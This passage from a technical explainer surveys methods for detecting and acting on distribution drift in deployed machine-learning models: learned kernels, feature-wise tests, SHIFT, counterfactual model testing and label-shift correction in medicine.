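An operator can learn a kernel from the data instead of choosing a reduction in advance. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) train a neural network to produce a kernel that makes the test as powerful as possible. Unlike a Gaussian kernel, which applies one bandwidth everywhere, a learned kernel can be more sensitive in some regions than in others. Liu and colleagues show that classifier-based tests are a special case of their method, and that learned kernels generally do better.

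As with moment trees, the operator has to train the kernel on some points and test on others, and a small training set may contain too few examples of the new distribution to learn from. The operator can reuse an old kernel instead of retraining, but a kernel trained to detect blurred images may fail to detect a change in colour.

### Why *Failing Loudly* favours feature-wise tests

Rabanser and colleagues compared dimensionality-reduction methods on two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). They simulated shifts such as added noise, rotations and missing classes, and tested reference images against new ones at a significance level of 0.05. The table shows the share of shifts that MMD and KS with Bonferroni detected. They ran MMD on at most 1,000 new images because of the computation it requires.

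| Data tested | Test | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | – |
| Random projections | KS | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Random projections | MMD | 31% | 54% | – |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43% | 61% | – |
| Class probabilities | KS | 47% | 70% | 79% |
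| Class probabilities | MMD | 35% | 50% | – |

KS on the class probabilities was the best method overall, but with 10,000 images it detected the weakest added noise only 10% of the time and images missing from one class 70% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a shift can vanish in any of these reductions, but speculate that this is very unlikely unless someone designs the shift to do so. The lender's scores suggest that it can also happen by accident, since incomes and debts often rise together.

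The study seems to contradict the survey's advice to avoid feature-wise tests, but the two set-ups differ. *Failing Loudly* applied a Bonferroni correction at a fixed cut-off, which controls the false alarms that worried Hinder and colleagues. Most of its shifts also changed many pixels or class probabilities individually, so separate tests had many chances to detect them. In the survey, only two features drifted, and on two of the three data sets only the relation between them changed, which feature-wise KS tests cannot detect however many features there are. The survey also used windows of 150 or 250 points, while the larger samples in *Failing Loudly* gave the tests enough power even after the correction.

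Reducing the number of features doesn't fully explain the difference, because KS did about as well as MMD even on raw pixels. The survey's warning applies most to uncorrected tests, small windows and drift in correlations. Feature-wise tests are a reasonable choice when they are corrected and the reduction makes the expected drift visible in single features.

Pullu and colleagues repeated part of *Failing Loudly* with KS on raw pixels, KS on random projections, and MMD. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by an average of 3 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the method. The largest unexplained gap was for random projections with 1,000 images, where the detection rate was about 14 points lower than in the original. They did not test class probabilities or autoencoders, so their results support the comparison on raw pixels but not the original paper's main recommendation.

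Its results also show how much the best test depends on the shift. When noise affected every image, the median p-value of KS on raw pixels fell below 0.05 with 50 images. MMD needed 1,000 images, and random projections needed 10,000. This may be because noise mainly changes how much a pixel varies, which a kernel test on many features detects poorly. But MMD was better at detecting missing classes. With 1,000 images, it detected 60% of these shifts on the digits, while neither version of KS detected more than 27%. On the objects, MMD detected 27%, and neither version of KS detected more than 13%.

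### Embeddings of aerial images

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested embeddings on a more realistic shift. They trained three networks to classify aerial photographs from one collection, then applied them to two other collections with different locations and image properties. On one of these, the accuracy of the smallest network, ResNet-18, fell from 98.2% to 84.4%.

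They then used detectors from two software libraries to compare the embeddings of windows of 16, 32 or 64 new images with reference embeddings. Larger windows generally increased the detection rate. For ResNet-18 on this collection, the Cramér-von Mises test had a consistently high detection rate, even with 16 images. This test is similar to KS but adds up squared gaps instead of taking the largest gap. A detector based on the Hellinger distance often missed the shift in small windows.

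The study measured the detection rate only on shifted images, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%. The results show that some tests respond quickly to a large shift in embeddings, but not how many false alarms they would raise on stable data. Switching to a different image collection is also a much larger change than the slow ageing of a camera, for example.

Almansour and Tonguz also tried methods that evaluate each image separately. These took 0.1 to 4 milliseconds per image and didn't need a full window, but their ROC-AUC for ResNet-18 was only 0.71 to 0.77. A drone that must react immediately might still need such a method.

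### Which studies tested dependence on time

Most of the evidence on high-dimensional inputs comes from tests that compare two samples, as the table shows.

| Study | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Hinder and colleagues, noise features | Dependence on time, but only with DAWIDD; the other detectors compared samples or divided the stream into segments |
| Hinder and colleagues, 250 points | Two samples, in the reported results for KS, MMD and D3 |
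| Reddi and colleagues | Two samples, and dependence between two vectors, neither of them time |
| Zhu and colleagues | Dependence between two vectors, neither of them time |
| Liu and colleagues | Two samples |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Two samples |
| Pullu and colleagues | Two samples |
| Almansour and Tonguz | Two samples |

The results about reductions should largely carry over to independence tests. Neither two-sample tests nor independence tests can detect a drift that disappears in the reduction, and HSIC uses the same data kernels as MMD. But the detection rates may not carry over, because an independence test also depends on the time kernel and doesn't receive the split point. None of these studies tested whether image embeddings or class probabilities were independent of time.

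An operator can run an HSIC test on the class probabilities or embeddings of a frozen network. A second test, which sums each raw feature's HSIC with time, can catch some drifts that don't show up in those probabilities or embeddings. If each test uses a significance level of 0.025, the chance of a false alarm in any one window is at most 5%.

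## Acting on an alarm: is the shift real, and does it hurt the model?

An alarm from an independence test is evidence that the data depend on time, but it doesn't show that the model has become worse. With enough data, even a trivial change can trigger an alarm. This is the main objection to the method, and good evidence supports it. *When to Trust a PFN* examined four tabular data sets, including hospital readmissions and credit defaults, where a shift reduced the model's accuracy by less than 4.84 percentage points, the study's threshold for harm. Five general shift detectors, including MMD, still separated shifted from unshifted data with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.9. The inputs had changed, but an operator who retrained the model in response would have gained little.

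One option is to make the null hypothesis more tolerant. *USAD* (2026), a study of detecting images that an attacker has manipulated, suggests raising an alarm only if the distance between two distributions exceeds an acceptable range. But distance doesn't reliably indicate harm. The attacks in that study change each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, which people can hardly see, and still fool a classifier. Defining the tolerance in terms of the model's loss is more useful, but measuring the loss normally requires labels.

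Some methods estimate a model's loss without new labels. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Amoukou and colleagues trained a second model to predict the original model's errors. Such a model learns from old labels, so it can't detect a change in how labels depend on inputs if the distribution of inputs stays the same.

The alternative is to keep the sensitive test and treat its alarm as the start of an investigation:

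1. Confirm the change on fresh data.
2. Measure its size.
3. Find out when it happened, and in which features or regions of the data.
4. Obtain labels for a sample of points from before and after the change.
5. Test whether the label depends on time given the input, and whether the model's errors have risen.

### What a needless reset costs

An operator could retrain after every alarm without investigating it. In their 2023 paper on supervised drift detection, Hinder and colleagues measured how much this hurts a model when the alarms are false. They created drift-free streams of 1,000 points from ten data sets and ran three models that learn as data arrive: a Hoeffding tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a set of decision rules. They reset each model at fixed intervals of between 25 and 1,000 points and repeated the process 200 times.

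Accuracy fell as resets became more frequent, but resets about 200 or more points apart barely reduced it. These were small models that learn quickly, and a large neural network would need far more data to recover from a reset. An operator who retrains on old and new data together also loses less accuracy than one who retrains from scratch. For a busy service with one false alarm a month, the expense of new labels and staff time is likely to matter more than the lost accuracy.

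### Confirming the change and measuring its size

A second test on new data removes most false alarms. The hourly monitor described earlier, with a cut-off of 0.01, raises 7.2 false alarms a month. If the second test has a 5% chance of repeating each one, 0.36 a month remain, or about one every three months.

The second test should compare fresh points with older ones from before the suspected change. The older points should not come from the window that caused the alarm, because that window may have looked unusual by chance. Repeating the first test on a fresh window can miss a real shift. If the distribution changed abruptly last week, all of this week's points come from the new distribution, so data and time are independent within this week. The comparison with older points may still find no shift if a short fault has ended, so it is worth checking the logs before dismissing the alarm.

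A small p-value doesn't mean a large change, so the operator should also compute a confidence interval for the size of the change. Suppose the share of phone users at the music service is 50% in one sample and 51% in the next. With 100,000 users in each sample, the 95% interval for the rise runs from 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points, so an operator who has decided that shifts below five points don't matter can rule out one that does. With 1,000 users in each, the interval runs from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 5.4.

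For data with many features, the operator can use the ROC-AUC from D3 to measure the size of the shift. In the phone example it is 0.505, barely above chance. But a shift that is small on average can still be large for a few users, so the operator should also check where it occurred.

### Finding when and where the data changed

ShapeDD or KCpD can estimate the time of the change. With that split point, the operator can look for the affected region. A point x lies in a drifting region if the distribution of arrival times at x differs from the overall one:

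P(T | X = x) ≠ P(T).

If half of all points arrived after the change, but 90 of the 100 points in some region did, that region has probably drifted.

Regions can also differ in how they drift. Hinder and Hammer (2021), in *Concept Drift Segmentation via Kolmogorov-Trees*, give the example of a football club that joins the Premier League. News about the league and the club's home town changes, but most other news doesn't. Their method grows decision trees, choosing each split to maximize the KS statistic between the arrival times on its two sides. A branch stops growing when no split gives a low enough p-value. On artificial data with 18 clusters and five noise features, the trees correctly classified 71% of points as drifting or not, compared with 58% for the best of three other methods.

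Finding the region that drifted is harder than detecting the drift, because each region contains only some of the data. In their 2023 survey, Hinder and colleagues tested three methods on the shifted square, with the time of the change known. One, which divides the space into boxes without regard to arrival times, was barely better than chance. Another, which compares each point's neighbours, rarely reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6. The third, a random forest that predicts which period a point came from, was nearly perfect with enough data, but only if the drift lined up with the features. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers rotated the data.

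*Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that locates drift without a separate test in each region. It trains a classifier on a random sample of the points to predict whether a point came before or after the change. For each left-out point, it compares the score for "before" with the scores of other left-out points that did come before. If there are 99 of these and all score higher, the p-value for "before" is 1/100, so the point probably lies in a drifting region. The method does the same for "after", keeps the lower of the two p-values, and takes the median over many random samples. Even without drift, the lower value is at most 0.05 for about 10% of points in any one round, so it is safer to use the results to rank points.

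This method gave the best ranking on two sets of images where whole classes appeared or disappeared, when it used a small neural network. A harder test used photographs of tench, a kind of fish, that faced one way before the change and the other way after it. No method beat chance with 60 images on each side of the change, the window size used in the easier tests. With 250 on each side, this method was again the best, but only with decision trees; with the neural network, it did worse than an older tree-based method. An operator would therefore have to try several classifiers.

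Some changes affect every point. If a sensor degrades, all later readings are slightly wrong, so a list of affected points is of little use. The survey recommends explaining the classifier that separates old from new points, for example by shuffling one feature at a time and measuring how much the classifier's accuracy drops. A large drop when the temperature column is shuffled would suggest checking the thermometer first.

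### Labels and the two-stage scheme

The number of labels the operator needs depends on how large a rise in error they want to show. Suppose a model had a 10% error rate on a large test set, and the rate has since risen to 15%. About 250 labelled points from after the change give an 80% chance of showing, at the 0.05 significance level, that the rate has risen at all. Showing with the same probability that it has risen by more than two percentage points takes about 775. Labelling only the affected region takes fewer labels, but the resulting error rate applies only to that region.

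The labels also make it possible to test for real drift, which is the second stage of the scheme Hinder and colleagues propose in their 2023 paper. In the first stage, an unsupervised detector finds possible change points, so the second stage only has to compare the periods before and after each one.

The second test must take the input into account. Suppose 2% of a bank's payments in shops and 10% of its online payments are fraudulent. If the online share grows from 20% to 50%, the overall fraud rate rises from 3.6% to 6%. The label then depends on time, but the rate within each channel has not changed, so there is no real drift. With continuous inputs, the second test needs one of the assumptions described earlier, because no test of this kind works for every distribution. One option is to compare a model trained on both periods with separate models trained on each period. If the separate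 models predict new labels better, and the models are flexible enough for the data, the rule has probably changed.

An earlier paper, *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018), had already proposed requesting labels only after an alarm. Its first method monitors a classifier's average uncertainty about its predictions. When that uncertainty rises significantly, the method requests labels for equally many points before and after the suspected change. It then trains a classifier on each side, tests it on the other, and discards the alarm if the errors are no higher than usual for random splits. Yu and colleagues report better results than DDM with far fewer labels.

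The second stage can only remove alarms, so it reduces false alarms but can't detect a drift the first stage missed. If the labels in the cross example swap, the classifier stays as certain as before, so this method never triggers a request for labels. An operator who monitors without labels should therefore also label a small random sample at regular intervals.

The model may not need replacing even when real drift is confirmed. The most direct check is to train a candidate on labeled data from after the change and compare it with the current model on other recent labeled data. This comparison can also reveal a possible improvement when the current model's error rate hasn't risen, as with the moved clusters.

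### SHIFT: who is affected, and why

A model's average accuracy can hide serious harm to a minority. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. Despite this small difference, the model could be much worse for some group of patients.

Their method, SHIFT, takes labelled data from two settings, which could also be two periods. The operator first chooses the smallest group that matters and the largest acceptable increase in loss. SHIFT then works in two stages:

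- **Where?** It tests whether the loss has risen by more than the tolerance in any sufficiently large group. It tests separately for the effects of changed inputs and of a changed rule from inputs to labels. One part of the data serves to find a candidate group and the rest to test it, so a group that looks bad only by chance rarely passes.
- **How?** If it finds such a group, it tests whether a change in just a few features could explain the damage.

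In a simulation with ten features, only points with extreme values of one feature shifted. SHIFT detected the changed rule in 56% of runs, compared with 26% for a kernel test of conditional independence and 6% for MMD. When only the inputs changed, SHIFT detected the shift in 94% of runs, the kernel test in 0% and MMD in 46%. In another simulation, two features shifted but the model used only one of them. KS flagged both features, while SHIFT flagged only the one the model used.

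Singh and colleagues also applied a model of health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana, where its accuracy fell by 13.7% on average and by 19.4% in a group that made up half of the population. Retraining the model for everyone raised its ROC-AUC from 0.69 to 0.73, while updating it only for the affected group, using demographic features, raised it to 0.75. In one subgroup, the ROC-AUC was 0.42 with the general update and 0.66 with the targeted one. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so this is only modest evidence for targeted updates.

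The hospital case is more convincing because the researchers found the cause. A readmission model lost 6.1% of its accuracy in a second hospital, and 15.4% in a subgroup of about 42% of its patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted differently. After the researchers corrected this feature, the test for harm from changed inputs was no longer significant.

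SHIFT lists a feature as a possible explanation when its test fails to rule that feature out. With little data, the test can rule out few features, so a long list may only mean that the sample was small. Someone who knows the data still has to check each candidate.

### Counterfactual model testing: people or pipeline?

The hospital's problem was a fault in the data, and retraining would have been the wrong first response. Counterfactual model testing, which Leest and colleagues introduced in October 2026, distinguishes such faults from changes in the population and estimates how much each repair would help.

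The main example is a music service whose model predicts which users will cancel. A failed join fills the users' activity counts with zeros. Users who really have stopped listening are more likely to cancel, but a failed join doesn't change how likely anyone is to cancel.

Each existing method for estimating performance without current labels assumes either that users' behaviour has changed or that the data is faulty. Importance weighting gives more weight to past users who resemble the current ones, which suits a change in behaviour. Optimal transport changes past users' recorded features but keeps their labels, which suits a data fault. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score.

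| What changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changed, simply assuming that the model performed as before gave an error of only 0.06, better than either method.

Counterfactual model testing reproduces both changes on past data with known labels. If the age field is now missing for 60% of users, the method deletes ages from the old records at the same rate and fills the gaps as the live system does. It then reweights the old records to match current users on features that the fault didn't affect. Running the model on these records gives an estimate of its current performance. Undoing one fault and rerunning the model shows how much that repair would improve performance.

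Across twelve public data sets with missing-value faults, the method's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. However, assuming no change was slightly more accurate than the method for estimating the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing values.

The size of a data fault is a poor guide to its urgency, as a simulated 12-week deployment of the cancellation model shows. Labels arrived 37 days late. In week 6, a join failed for many users, but fixing it would have gained little, while a less obvious error in the payment types did more damage. In week 12, fixing an outdated activity table would even have lowered the F1 score.

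The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The cause is unknown, but the method can't reproduce a change in how labels depend on inputs, so it isn't a substitute for labels. All the faults in the study were simulated, and the main experiments assumed that the operator had already identified them. Identifying faults in practice requires the pipeline to record details such as whether each join succeeded and how old each table is.

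### How the steps fit together in medicine

Dolin and colleagues propose a similar sequence for medical AI. A hospital first tests for a change in the data. If it finds one, it tests whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a tolerance set in advance on clinical grounds. If so, it looks for the affected patient groups, collects labels from them and recalibrates the model. A separate test can check whether performance still meets a fixed minimum.

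They also suggest testing whether the joint distribution of inputs and correct predictions has changed, to find local failures that don't show up in the average. But this distribution changes whenever the inputs do, even if the model is still as reliable for every kind of patient. After an alarm about the inputs, such a test adds little unless it compares similar patients.

Labels are the main bottleneck. Hospitals can substitute an outcome they observe sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, but its relation to the real outcome may also drift. They can also choose the most informative patients to label, using methods that keep the test valid.

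A pure label shift can be corrected by adjusting the predicted probabilities, without training a new model. Suppose the share of patients with flu rises from 10% to 20%, and the model gives a patient a 30% probability of flu. The hospital multiplies this by 0.20/0.10 and the 70% probability of no flu by 0.80/0.90, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The patient's adjusted probability of flu is 49%.

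Dolin and colleagues argue against models that update themselves continuously. Such models need frequent labels and can adapt to random fluctuations. They are also hard to audit, and regulators expect reproducible versions. Their proposal appears in a position paper, which leaves the shortage of labels and the search for affected groups as open problems.

Retraining can also go wrong when the model has influenced its own labels. If a hospital gives extra care to patients the model rates as high risk, fewer of them return. A new model trained on these outcomes may no longer rate such patients as high risk, and the hospital may then withdraw the care that kept them well. Before retraining, the hospital therefore has to record who received extra care and account for it.
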